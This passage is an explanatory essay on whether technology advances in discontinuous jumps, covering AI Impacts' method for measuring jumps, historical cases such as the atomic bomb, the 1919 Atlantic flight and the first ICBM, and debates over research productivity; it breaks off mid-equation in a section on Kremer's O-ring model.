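# Whether technology advances in jumps, and how the difficulty of a step differs from the capability it unlocks

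## What a discontinuous innovation is

A discontinuous innovation is a single advance that puts a technology well ahead of its past trend. The usual example is the atomic bomb. In 1940 the strongest explosives were at most about twice as powerful as TNT per kilogram, and chemists had needed roughly a thousand years to get there from about half the power of TNT. The nuclear weapons of 1945 were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT per kilogram, according to Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*, a survey of past technologies.

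Whether a gain of that size in five years counts as a jump depends on how fast explosives were improving before it. If explosives had already been doubling in strength about every five months before the war, the bomb would have fit the existing trend. 1945 stands out because progress had been so slow over the previous thousand years.

### Metrics, trends and growth rates

A capability metric is a measure of how well a technology does something. Examples are explosive energy per kilogram and hours to cross the Atlantic. Every technology has many such metrics. Most of the definitions in use come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how artificial intelligence may develop. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists several metrics for the cotton gin, the machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, including cotton ginned per minute in a laboratory, cotton ginned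 per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton and the number of injuries to workers. An invention can jump ahead on one metric and barely change another. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* found, for example, that nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper way to buy explosive force.

Metrics that jump are also easy to construct. AI Impacts gives the example of seltzer deliveries to one street, which jump when a household there finds out which grocer sells it cheapest. The survey excluded such metrics. So a claim that an innovation was discontinuous is incomplete without a metric, and uninteresting unless somebody had a reason to care about that metric beforehand.

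The trend is the curve through the earlier records, continued forward. A discontinuity is a single advance that lands well above that curve. A change of growth rate is a lasting rise or fall in the speed of progress, with or without a jump in level. Land speed records show a change of rate with almost no jump. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the record's annual gain rose from 1.8 miles per hour to 164, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). Yet no single record stood more than ten years ahead of a straight line through all the records, because the new ones followed each other so closely. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858, is closer to a pure jump. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and on many measures forty years passed before anyone built a larger one.

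Grace noticed that sharp changes in a trend's rate of progress very often coincide with a jump somewhere in the same trend. In 1956, for example, a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, put the airspeed record 19 years ahead of its trend, and the record then rose by 129 miles per hour a year, up from 16. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress soon, rather than a return to the old pace.

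### The size of a jump, in years

How large was a given jump? The units of the metric are no help, since nobody can compare a gain in kelvins with a gain in knots. AI Impacts therefore converts the gain into time. It asks how long the old trend would have needed to produce the same gain, and then subtracts the years that really went by since the last record. For a metric that had been rising in a straight line by *r* units a year:

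jump in years = (new value − old value) / *r* − years since the old record

In the group's example, a metric stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

If the metric had been growing exponentially, by a constant percentage each year, the ratio of the two values matters and their difference does not:

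jump in years = ln(new value / old value) / *g* − years since the old record

Here *g* is the earlier growth rate, the logarithm of the ratio of the earlier period's last record to its first, divided by the years between them. Counting doublings gives the same answer with less algebra.

Suppose a technology stands still for a century and then makes up the whole century's expected progress in one day. Because of the subtraction at the end, the formula gives a jump of zero, though someone living through that day might well call it a jump.

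The size of a jump depends on the curve used to extrapolate past progress. Suppose the best pump in the world moved 100 litres a minute in 1900 and 200 in 1950, and a new design moved 800 in 1955. On a straight line, pumps had been improving by two litres a minute each year, so the extra 600 would have taken 300 years. It took five, so the jump is 295 years. On an exponential, pumps had been doubling every 50 years, so the two doublings from 200 to 800 would have taken 100 years, and the jump is 95 years. For any new record above the old one, an exponential through the same two earlier points gives a smaller jump than a straight line.

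A jump can be much smaller still when measured against a curve that grows faster than an exponential. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships, which the survey used because it had no long series for all ships. But the warship data fit a hyperbola better, a curve that goes to infinity at a definite date, and AI Impacts found that the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

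Choosing the past trend requires judgment. AI Impacts treats a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and leans towards exponential in ambiguous cases. The researcher also decides where the relevant past begins. If a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then climbed steeply, the researcher should probably compare a 1992 record with the trend since 1967, because the slower average since 1900 would make the record look far more remarkable than it was. After one jump, AI Impacts keeps the old trend as its best guess, and it starts a new trend only from the third point of an apparent new growth mode. The start of a fast period may therefore count as two jumps, and everything after that as ordinary progress.

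By convention, a jump of at least ten years counts as substantial and one of at least a hundred as large, so the invented pump is a large discontinuity on one curve and doesn't qualify on the other. Researchers need at least two earlier points to measure a jump. But two is very few, and many real series are short or irregular, so a new record will often miss whatever trend line a researcher drew. AI Impacts therefore uses the term "robust discontinuity" for a point that lies clearly outside every plausible continuation of the earlier trend, in the judgment of a researcher who has looked at the data. The pump would probably not qualify, since two points cannot show whether the growth was linear or exponential. The bomb easily qualifies, since AI Impacts puts it about 7,000 years ahead on its main curve and more than 3,000 on the alternatives it tried.

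### Metrics that start from zero

The formula breaks down for anything that did not exist before. The number of Xootr kick scooters in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production. Because the earlier rate of progress was zero, the first scooter equals infinitely many years of progress on this measure. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) uses this example to explain why the survey leaves such cases out. Every metric that starts at zero has a moment like this, so if these cases counted, every such metric would have a discontinuity and the term would be useless.

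Leaving out first versions of a technology could miss some jumps, because a first version might already be good. The first aeroplane did not fly far or fast, but it was 40 feet wide, and nobody had worked up to that size through a series of flying machines that began at the width of an albatross. Few people care about wingspan, so the example leaves open whether a new technology could start high on something that matters to everyone.

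AI Impacts thinks an important new ability is unlikely to appear without a jump in some older metric, and its argument is good. If the ability is important, people were almost certainly pursuing the same end by other means, so a broader and older metric exists that must also jump. A machine with a trait that could transform the economy would have to improve the ability to turn resources into profit, which people have been making progress on for a very long time. Similarly, the number of nuclear explosions began at zero, but energy per kilogram of explosive had a history going back a thousand years, and nuclear weapons were a clear jump in it. The argument's weakness is that someone has to find the broader metric and have data on it. AI Impacts concedes that it may not have looked properly at very broad metrics when it considered unusual technologies.

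### Fast, discontinuous and surprising

People arguing about sudden progress often confuse three claims: that progress was fast, that it jumped, and that it surprised people. The atomic bomb fits all three, so it is a poor case for telling them apart. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists did not generally think such a weapon was possible a few years before it was used.

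Progress can be very fast without any jump. The brightest artificial light sources became about half a percent brighter each year until the 1940s, then an average of 90 percent brighter each year for 65 years, mostly because of lasers. Once that pace was established, a laser nearly twice as bright as the previous year's was on trend. Similarly, if AI systems speed up the work of building better AI systems, each step would come only a little faster than the one before. Such a feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, as AI Impacts points out, although a fast enough loop would feel much like one to people living through it.

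A jump can be predictable. When the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile in 1957, the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic rose several hundred years ahead of trend. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can cover a long distance only if it starts out very fast. Grace roughly calculates that it needs about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at its narrowest point, many times the speed of any aeroplane that had made the crossing. Rocket speeds had been climbing faster than aeroplane speeds. Anyone who plotted the two could have predicted that the record would jump when a rocket first had the range, although they could not have predicted it from past crossing speeds alone.

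A discovery can be surprising without being a clear jump. Superconductors are materials that carry electricity with no resistance when they are cold enough, and physicists understood the accepted theory of 1957 to rule them out above about 30 kelvins. In 1986 researchers found a superconductor that worked at around that limit. The discovery upset the theory and won a Nobel Prize, and the material was a ceramic, which was a very odd place to look. But the record temperature had been rising unevenly for decades, and Grace does not count the new value as a robust discontinuity. The clear break in the temperature trend came the following year, when a related ceramic worked at over 90 kelvins.

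### Two senses of a small innovation

So far "large" and "small" have referred to a gain on a metric. In ordinary talk, people can call an innovation small for two different reasons. They may mean that the difficulty of the step was low, because improving on the previous best version took little work, money or time, and few failed attempts. Or they may mean that the unlocked capability was small, because people could do little afterwards that they could not do before.

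The size of a jump in years does not measure how difficult the step was, and it tracks the capability unlocked only as well as the chosen metric does. The *Great Eastern* was an enormous undertaking and far ahead of its time in size, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years, until it began laying telegraph cable across the Atlantic. As a passenger and cargo ship, it unlocked very little. People worry about the opposite case, in which an easy step unlocks a great deal of capability.

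If a capability grows gradually, even quickly, a forecaster can extend the curve to estimate roughly when it will reach a given level. The curve shows no sign of a jump before it happens. AI Impacts therefore argues that if a large jump in AI is likely, researchers should spend less time on when present trends will reach human level, and more on how to prepare or how to get a warning some other way. Sometimes another metric can provide that warning, as rocket speed would have for the missile, so AI Impacts recommends looking for measures that do not change abruptly.

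If great capabilities always took great effort, observers could also get some warning from budgets, hiring and failed attempts, though a government can hide even a very large programme, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project. But watching effort will not help either if a step that looks routine to the people taking it can unlock a great capability.

### Where the debate came from

This way of posing the question comes largely from an argument about AI. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated, in a series of blog posts, whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. The posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, which build up across a large community of makers and users, and that a few key ideas are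 rarely enough. Yudkowsky, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, listed sources of discontinuity and pointed to human brains, which he considered effectively discontinuous with those of chimpanzees despite the short evolutionary distance. The debate didn't settle the matter. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) was disappointed that it had changed so few minds, and began a written collection of the arguments. The AI researcher Paul Christiano published his own account at the same time. By then AI Impacts was already looking for historical precedents. It published the first version of its survey in 2015 and the last substantial update in 2020. Nuño Sempere independently used the same method in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*.

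## How hard a step was and how much it made possible

A chart of records shows how fast a capability improved, but not how much work went into improving it. Two jumps of the same size can therefore have quite different causes. In one case, the usual handful of people found something far better than they usually did. In the other, far more people than usual worked on the problem. A simple identity separates the two:

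capability gained per year = capability gained per unit of difficulty × difficulty overcome per year

This identity is introduced here to separate the two senses in which an innovation can be small. Growth economists use a similar equation, described below, for a different purpose. The identity is true by definition, because the units of difficulty cancel, so it cannot explain why a jump happened. But when the left side jumps, at least one factor on the right must have jumped too.

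### One jump with two possible causes

In the invented pump example, the best pump moved 100 litres a minute in 1900, 200 in 1950 and 800 in 1955. We can measure difficulty in person-years, each being one person's work for one year. If ten engineers worked on pumps from 1900 to 1950, their 500 person-years of work raised the flow by 100 litres a minute, or 0.2 litres a minute per person-year. Together, the ten engineers added two litres a minute each year. From 1950 to 1955, the flow rose by 120 litres a minute each year, 60 times as fast.

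Perhaps the team still had ten engineers, working no harder than in 1930, and one of them found a better shape for the blades. In that case, the five years amounted to 50 person-years of work, and each person-year added 12 litres a minute, 60 times as much as before.

Or perhaps a government facing floods hired 600 engineers, and nobody had a particularly good idea. They put in 3,000 person-years, 60 times the previous effort, and each person-year still yielded 0.2 litres a minute.

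Both stories fit the same records, so the records alone cannot show which is true. A mixture is also possible. Because the factors multiply, six times the effort at ten times the return would also produce this pump. The flood story overstates how much a large group can do, since some work has to happen in order. 600 people rarely do in five years what ten people would have done in 300, so a real burst of effort would probably have to be larger.

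The cause affects what happens next. When the flood money runs out and 590 engineers leave, pumps go back to gaining two litres a minute each year. After the new blade, progress could stop if the shape was a one-off, or stay fast if others can improve on it.

### Four combinations

Difficulty and gain can each be small or large by the standards of the technology in question, which makes four combinations.

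| | Small gain | Large gain |
|---|---|---|
| Small difficulty | A slightly better audio player | The record superconductor of 1987, counting only the work done since 1986 |
| Large difficulty | The *Great Eastern* as a passenger ship | The first lasting telegraph cable across the Atlantic |

Most new products are like the audio player in an AI Impacts example. People can copy a new player onto many machines at once, but on each machine it replaces one that was only slightly worse, so little changes. Costly projects that achieve little are probably common too, but they seldom appear in lists of records, and the *Great Eastern* appears only because of its size.

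The Manhattan Project belongs with the telegraph cable in the table. Human intelligence would count as an easy step with a large gain if the argument from human evolution is right. The superconductor would move down a row if we started counting from 1911, when physicists found the first one.

### What counts as difficulty

The difficulty of a step can mean four different things. It can mean the effort spent getting from the previous best version to the new one, or that effort plus the effort spent on every prerequisite. It can also mean the effort of searching before anyone knows the answer, or the effort of copying the answer once somebody has found it.

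How hard a step was and how much it made possible can differ enormously for the same innovation. Until 1858, the fastest way to get a message from New York to London was a ship that took over a week. A telegraph cable worked for about a month that year, and a lasting one followed in 1866. According to Grace, less than a day seems to have passed between the cable ship's arrival in port and the first telegraphs. Counting only that day's work would understate how hard the step was, because there had been four earlier attempts: one in 1857, two in 1858 and one in 1865, when the cable snapped after more than a thousand miles and the crew lost the end at sea. Before any of these, engineers had spent years developing the telegraph on land.

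Crediting the whole gain to the last part is an easy mistake when a result needs several parts. Suppose a machine needs four parts and does nothing until all four work. Engineers spend 396 person-years on the first three and four person-years on the last, and the finished machine delivers 1,000 units of some capability. That is 250 units per person-year if we count only the work on the last part, but 2.5 if we count all the work. The last part looks a hundred times more productive than the project as a whole only because it was finished last. If the engineers had finished it first, it would have produced no gain at that point.

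Both figures are useful. A team that already has the other three parts is four person-years away from the whole gain, and anyone estimating when the machine will appear needs to know that. But this doesn't mean that the capability took little work overall, or that another four person-years will add another 1,000 units.

Measuring how hard a step was requires deciding how much earlier work to count, and prerequisites have no natural starting point. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in a modified bomber, so much of what they needed already existed for other reasons. It would be absurd to count all the work that went into aviation as part of their flight, but counting only the modifications would badly understate what it took to cross an ocean by air. A workable rule is to count all the work people did for the step itself and list separately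 what they took over from others.

The history of superconductors shows how hard it can be to find the right material. The first known superconductor, mercury, worked below 4.2 kelvins, and physicists took 75 years to raise the record to around 30. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, who found the ceramic that reached it in 1986, had been concentrating on oxides since 1983. By 1988, researchers working on similar materials had raised the record by about another 95 kelvins, to about 125. Their experiments were not necessarily easier to carry out, but they knew which materials to try. The effort that went into the search also includes the work of everyone who looked elsewhere during those 75 years.

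A simple answer can still be hard to find. AI Impacts discusses the argument that people should discover a simple technology in very few steps, perhaps one, so that each step brings a large share of its value. This argument uses the length of the recipe to judge how long the search will take. A short recipe is usually easy to copy, but physicists took decades to arrive at "try copper oxides".

Copying can mean producing more units of a finished design or building one's own version after a rival has succeeded. Producing more units is nearly always much cheaper than making the first, and for software it requires no factory. A team building its own version may have to redo much of the original work, but it knows from the start that the thing is possible.

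### Measures of difficulty

Person-years are the most direct measure of effort on the last step, if the records exist. Spending is easier to find and covers equipment as well as people, but it also rises with wages. Both measures work for prerequisites too, provided someone decides how far back to count.

The number of failed attempts is one measure of how much searching a step required. Historians can count the telegraph's failures because they were large, expensive and public. But a chemist who spends a month on the wrong compound often leaves no record of it, so counts of failures tend to be too low.

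Another measure of search is the lag between when a step becomes feasible and when somebody achieves it. If the ingredients were available for 30 years and plenty of people wanted the result, the idea was probably hard to find. But the lag is also long when nobody wants the result. In the First World War the German army shelled Paris from 75 miles away with the Paris Gun, a huge cannon whose shells rose about 25 miles. The previous altitude record that Grace knows of was around one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building, since it carried a small payload, wore out its barrel and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. In that case the jump in altitude reflects a change in what an army wanted and is weak evidence of a breakthrough.

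Elapsed time is also a misleading measure of difficulty when hardly anybody is working on the problem. Lack of support accounted for most of the eight years between the first two working Atlantic cables. Cyrus Field, who led all five attempts, could not raise the capital for another attempt until 1864.

The natural measure of how hard a step is to copy is the time until a second team succeeds. A short interval can mean that copying was easy, or that the second team was nearly there anyway. In 1919 a newspaper prize had drawn a field of competitors, so another crew would presumably have crossed the Atlantic soon after Alcock and Brown. That would have shown that the last step was easy for anyone with a good aeroplane of the time, but nothing about copying, since the other crews had prepared independently. Secrecy can also lengthen the interval even when the work is easy.

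### Research productivity

Some economists have tried to measure difficulty across whole industries. The best-known attempt is by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They start from an equation in growth theory, in which a technology's growth rate is the number of researchers times the productivity of each. Turned around, it gives their measure:

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

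The effective number of researchers is calculated from spending on research and development (R&D), so a highly paid researcher counts for more than a poorly paid one. Research productivity is then the percentage gain per unit of difficulty.

Their most famous case is the computer chip. From 1971 to 2014, manufacturers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a steady growth rate of around 35 percent a year. Over the same period the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or about 7 percent a year. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* describes a similar pattern in farming. The yields of major US crops grew by about 1.5 percent a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research effort behind them rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* collects complementary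 evidence from other studies.

If this is right, a smooth trend doesn't show that the steps along it are equally hard. Transistor counts grew at the same pace in 2014 as in 1971, although each doubling had become far more expensive.

#### The choice of scale

The most serious objection is that the difficulty of a step depends on the unit used to measure progress. Suppose the 1955 pump took 1,000 person-years to develop. Each person-year then added 0.6 litres a minute, three times as much as before, which suggests that pumps had become much easier to improve. But the engineers also doubled the flow twice in those 1,000 person-years, and the old rate was already one doubling per 500, which suggests that nothing had changed. More data on pumps and engineers would not settle which conclusion is right.

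Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, do the same with chips, using two assumptions that fit the same growth curve. Research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors, but rose 64,197-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, because chips were gaining transistors over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971.

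Bloom and colleagues use percentages because growth economists usually do. They call this a convenient definition, and say a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. For medicine, they instead count years of life saved, because life expectancy has tended to rise by a steady number of years rather than a steady percentage. Guzey and colleagues object that choosing a scale to match the historical pace makes measured output roughly constant whatever the pace was, so research productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises. They calculate that on the medical data, percentages would have given a 1.9-fold fall in productivity, while a logarithmic relation between ideas and life expectancy would have given a 1.2-fold rise.

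In a reply printed with the critics' essay, Bloom and his co-authors agree that ideas have no natural unit. They chose exponential growth because it underlies the long rise in living standards, and they ask whether anybody really believes that the world had as many researchers of constant quality working on chips in 1975 as in 2005. This is a good answer to the question in their alternative title, since sustaining constant percentage growth in transistors did take more and more people. It does not show that a typical idea was harder to have in 2014 than in 1971, which is often what people want to know when they judge a single innovation.

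#### The count of researchers

The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. Chip companies also research other things, and when Bloom and colleagues leave out work unrelated to semiconductors, the 18-fold rise in researchers shrinks to eightfold. Guzey and colleagues then add three assumptions: that other uses of semiconductors account for half of what remains, that the average researcher has become four times less productive because the best people went into software, and that ageing companies have become half as efficient. Together, these would mean that ideas had become twice as easy to find. But Guzey and colleagues are guessing at these figures, and they think it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed for a doubling stayed constant.

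The worry about talent has some support. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, cite work by Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who show that average research productivity can fall for a while because more people move into research from other jobs. The newcomers may be less suited to research, even if the problems are no harder.

#### From ideas to growth

A growth rate also depends on what happens after the research. Asterisk gives the example of plant breeders who keep producing better seeds that farmers do not buy, because the farmers have not heard of them or think them too risky. Yields then stagnate, and a researcher who divides yield growth by research effort will conclude that better seeds have become harder to develop.

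Fort and colleagues avoid this by using patents as a measure of ideas. They linked US patents to Census Bureau records on all US businesses with employees, and found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017. They also estimated that a 1 percent increase in a given firm's R&D went with 0.26 percent more patents at the start of the period and 0.48 percent more by 2016. A firm that doubled its spending could expect about 20 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 40 percent more in the 2010s. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, but the results do not suggest that patentable ideas have become more expensive. They also suggest that a sudden increase in spending produces a less than proportional increase in patents, at least within one firm.

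Economists were puzzled that R&D had risen so much while growth had not. Fort and colleagues find that a firm's patents still predict its growth about as well as they used to, and that other factors are holding growth back. One possibility they mention is that firms now gain less from each other's ideas. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, points to a related cause: R&D has become more productive for the firm that does it, but its results also go out of date faster as rivals overtake one another.

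As Fort and colleagues concede, patents cover only some ideas. A patent count also does not measure how much each idea was worth to everyone else. Their evidence weakens the claim that research itself has become less productive, but the chip figures still measure how much effort each doubling took.

Even if steps become harder on average, an occasional step can still be easy. Guzey and colleagues point out that economists working a century or two ago would have had to study mechanical gears or vacuum tubes, and could not have known that the transistor would make these obsolete. Each line of research may slow down while new lines keep opening, so an average over 40 years of chip making is weak evidence about the chance that somebody will find an invention comparable to the transistor. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short forum post, adds that people also get better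 at finding ideas, so growth depends on the balance between the two.

### Feature, performance and value metrics

The gain per unit of difficulty also depends on the capability metric. Grace loosely sorts metrics into three kinds. A feature metric measures something good about a product that is not its main purpose. A performance metric measures roughly what the product is for. A value metric measures the product's worth minus its costs. For a passenger ship, the three might be its size, the number of people it carries each year and its profit. The *Great Eastern* excelled in size but failed to make a profit.

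A feature can jump because someone gave up other things to improve it. The Paris Gun's designers apparently traded accuracy and destructive power for range, and the greater range also brought greater altitude. A value metric would subtract what they gave up. This may partly explain why Grace found more jumps in features than in performance, though value metrics are also the hardest to find data for.

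Sometimes the gain doesn't show up in the obvious performance metric. Penicillin is famous for curing syphilis, but Grace's tentative reading of the literature is that it was not much more effective than the previous drug in patients who took either. It was far less unpleasant to take, so more people got treated. Its effect should therefore be sought in the full burden of treatment, including the suffering, but nobody has ready figures for that. Grace's rough impression is that penicillin was not a clear jump even by that measure, because treatment was already improving so fast. Not long before, doctors had been using mercury and deliberately infecting patients with malaria.

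Even within one kind of metric, small choices can change whether an advance counts as a discontinuity. The first Atlantic telegraph, in 1858, took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, compared with a week or more by ship. For short messages, this was a large discontinuity. But a ship could carry any number of words at once, and Grace calculates that ships were still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

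A gain on a metric also doesn't always unlock anything. If water flows into a mine at 500 litres a minute, the hypothetical 1955 pump makes the mine workable, which the 1950 pump could not do. If it flows in at 150, the older pump was already enough, and the extra 600 litres a minute make no difference to the miners. Finding out what an innovation unlocked therefore requires knowing what people were trying to do with it.

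Very broad value metrics have the opposite problem, because they also change for reasons unrelated to innovation. Bloom and colleagues measure progress across the US economy by total factor productivity, the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. Guzey and colleagues note that it fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16 percent and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Total factor productivity also falls in recessions, when companies produce less with the same factories.

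## Mechanisms that turn a small step into a large gain

A small step can produce a large gain in at least four ways. It can carry a technology past a threshold, supply the last missing part of a system, complete many combinations of parts at once, or give access to something that already exists. Each can look easier than it was, because people are tempted to ignore the work that came before it.

### A threshold on a second property

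A threshold is a level that one property must reach before progress on another has a visible effect. Aeroplanes became faster from 1903 onwards, but their speed could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could carry enough fuel to reach the other side. When one did, the record reflected years of gains in speed all at once.

#### The first non-stop Atlantic flight

Until 1919 passenger liners held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing. They had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years, and their owners competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner in regular service. By 1909 the record was an average of about 30 miles per hour.

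The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could reach about 30 miles per hour in 1903. Grace calculates that if it had crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a substantial discontinuity. This calculation favours the aeroplane, because it compares an aeroplane's top speed with a ship's average over thousands of miles. The first aeroplanes could not have made the crossing, since they flew only hundreds of feet and the shortest non-stop route is about 1,600 miles.

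Range then grew much faster than speed. Between 1905 and 1909 the airspeed record rose by about a quarter, from 38 to 48 miles per hour, while the distance record rose sixfold, from 24 to 146 miles. In February 1914 Karl Ingold flew 1,056 miles in a little over 16 hours. By then the *Daily Mail*, a London newspaper, had offered £10,000 for the first flight across the Atlantic in under 72 hours. The First World War suspended the competition but gave engineers a reason to build long-range bombers.

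Alcock and Brown crossed the Atlantic in a Vickers Vimy, a bomber with extra petrol tanks in place of its bomb racks. They left Newfoundland on 14 June 1919 and came down in an Irish bog the next morning, about 16 hours later. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) puts their average speed at 106 knots, about four times the record for ocean liners and 351 years ahead of the trend.

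A few weeks earlier, an American flying boat had crossed in several hops. Its longest hop covered more than half the ocean in about 15 hours, but the whole journey took more than ten days. A liner averaging 30 miles per hour could cover 3,000 miles in just over four days. In the air, the flying boat was much faster than a ship, but it took longer to cross the ocean because it had to keep stopping.

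The range threshold explains the timing and size of the 1919 jump much better than the change to a new technology does. People had already been flying aeroplanes for sixteen years by then. AI Impacts suggests that the jump supports a link between discontinuities and fundamental changes in technology, because aeroplanes were a new means of crossing the Atlantic.

The last step was small by the standards of aviation. Brown (1920), in *Flying the Atlantic in Sixteen Hours*, recalls that Vickers began building the machine on 13 February 1919, four months before the flight. The party of thirteen in Newfoundland consisted of the two airmen, ten men from the works and a specialist on the Rolls-Royce engines. The step was not especially cheap, since Brown says that firms entering such contests usually spent far more than the prize was worth. But it looks small mainly because the work done during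 the war, which was most of the effort, is not counted. Brown writes that flying was an expensive and dangerous pastime before the war, and credits the war with aviation's rapid progress afterwards.

#### The first intercontinental missile

Before 1957, the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic was by ship or aeroplane, so weapons and passengers shared the same speed record of 288 knots, set by a Lockheed Constellation airliner in 1945. On 21 August 1957, after two failed launches that year, the Soviet R-7 became the first missile to fly an intercontinental distance. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates its speed at around 10,000 knots, about 500 years ahead of the trend. The exact speed is uncertain, but Grace roughly calculates that the minimum time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes.

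A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it could hardly have crossed the Atlantic without breaking the speed record. A short calculation gives the minimum speed it needed.

Suppose the Earth is flat and has no air, and the missile sets off at speed *v* and at an angle *θ* above the horizontal. Its upward speed is *v* sin *θ*. Gravity, *g*, takes *v* sin *θ* / *g* seconds to bring that to zero and the same time again to bring the missile down. Throughout the flight, the missile moves forward at *v* cos *θ*. Its range *R* is the forward speed times the time in the air:

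*R* = *v* cos *θ* × 2*v* sin *θ* / *g* = *v*² sin 2*θ* / *g*

The sine can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 when *θ* is 45 degrees. The lowest launch speed that gives a range of *R* is therefore √(*gR*). At 45 degrees the forward speed is the launch speed divided by √2:

forward speed = √(*gR* / 2)

For 1,600 miles (about 2,575 kilometres), this comes to roughly 3,550 metres per second, or about 6,900 knots. That is about 24 times the speed of the Constellation, and the crossing takes about 12 minutes.

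A missile fired more steeply would take longer to cover the same distance, but it would need a higher launch speed. Engineers who were struggling to reach the range at all had no reason to choose such a path. The Earth's curvature and air resistance change the numbers somewhat but not the conclusion.

AI Impacts also calculated that the first missile would have been less than a hundred years ahead of trend only if its forward speed had been under 2,314 knots. At that speed it would have landed within 300 kilometres, about a ninth of the way across.

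Unlike the flight of 1919, the R-7 was a large step even without counting earlier rockets. Sergei Korolev's design bureau had been working on it since 1953, and the finished missile weighed 280 tonnes. Only the last addition to its range was small. A missile that fell a hundred miles short of the far coast would have been almost as good a rocket, but it would not have broken the crossing record. The critical mass of a nuclear weapon, below which a chain reaction dies out, is a similar threshold.

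#### Whether the trends gave warning

Someone who had followed both the speed and the range of aeroplanes could have predicted the 1919 jump, at least roughly. Between the end of 1909 and February 1914, the distance record doubled about every 18 months. At that pace, it would have passed 1,600 miles around the end of 1914. Ingold had averaged about 65 miles per hour, more than twice the speed of the fastest liner. A crossing at his speed in late 1914 would have been about 130 years ahead of the ship trend implied by AI Impacts' figures.

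This forecast would have been more than four years early, presumably because of the war, and would have underestimated the jump. It also equates a long flight over land with an ocean crossing, which needs better navigation and has nowhere safe to land. But it would have been far better than a forecast from the history of ships. Brown recalls that the *Daily Mail*'s flying prizes seemed impossible to win when the newspaper announced them, so most people evidently did not expect the crossing. A few did, including the American businessman Rodman Wanamaker, who ordered two flying boats for an attempt before the war.

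Forecasters needed a trend only to predict the missile's date, because its range fixes its minimum speed. They would also have had plenty of time to notice that rockets were faster than aeroplanes. By the simplified formula, any missile with a range of more than about three miles travels faster, on average, than the Constellation.

Grace adds that the missile would not have been a discontinuity if aeroplanes had reached thousands of knots before any rocket had the range. Grace also leaves open how common this pattern is. It looks easier to spot in hindsight than it was, because we now know which two properties to plot.

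A threshold produces no jump if the new technology is no better than the old one when it reaches the threshold, as would have happened with a long-range aeroplane in 1903. The jump is also much smaller if a technology that falls short is still of some use. If ships had been waiting every 300 miles to refuel aeroplanes quickly, crossing times would probably have fallen gradually as the hops became longer. The threshold also differs between routes. Aeroplanes could cross the English Channel long before they could cross the Atlantic, so the average speed over many sea routes would have risen more smoothly than the record on any one of them.

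### The last missing part

Parts are complementary when a result needs all of them, so the weakest one limits the whole. Suppose a factory passes each product through ten machines in turn. Nine of them can handle 100 units an hour, but the tenth can handle only one, so the factory makes one unit an hour. Speeding up the tenth machine to match the others multiplies output by 100, while doubling the speed of any other machine leaves output unchanged.

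How much the repair gains depends on the next-weakest part. If a second machine could handle only three units an hour, fixing the slowest would triple output and no more. In a chain like this:

largest gain from fixing one part = capacity of the second-weakest part / capacity of the weakest part

A hundredfold gain therefore requires one part to be far behind all the others. Engineers who can identify the slowest part usually work on it first, which is one reason complementary parts often slow progress instead. A large gap is more likely to last when nobody knows which part is slow or how to fix it.

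#### Kremer's O-ring model

The economist Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, describes a less abrupt kind of dependence. The name comes from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather caused one of them, the O-rings, to malfunction. In Kremer's model, making a product takes *n* tasks. The quality of a task, *q*, is the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after a worker has done it. A quality of 0.95 could mean a 5 percent chance of ruining the product, or a certain loss of 5 percent of its value. Expected output is:

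*y* = *k*^α × (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *qₙ*) × *n* × *B*

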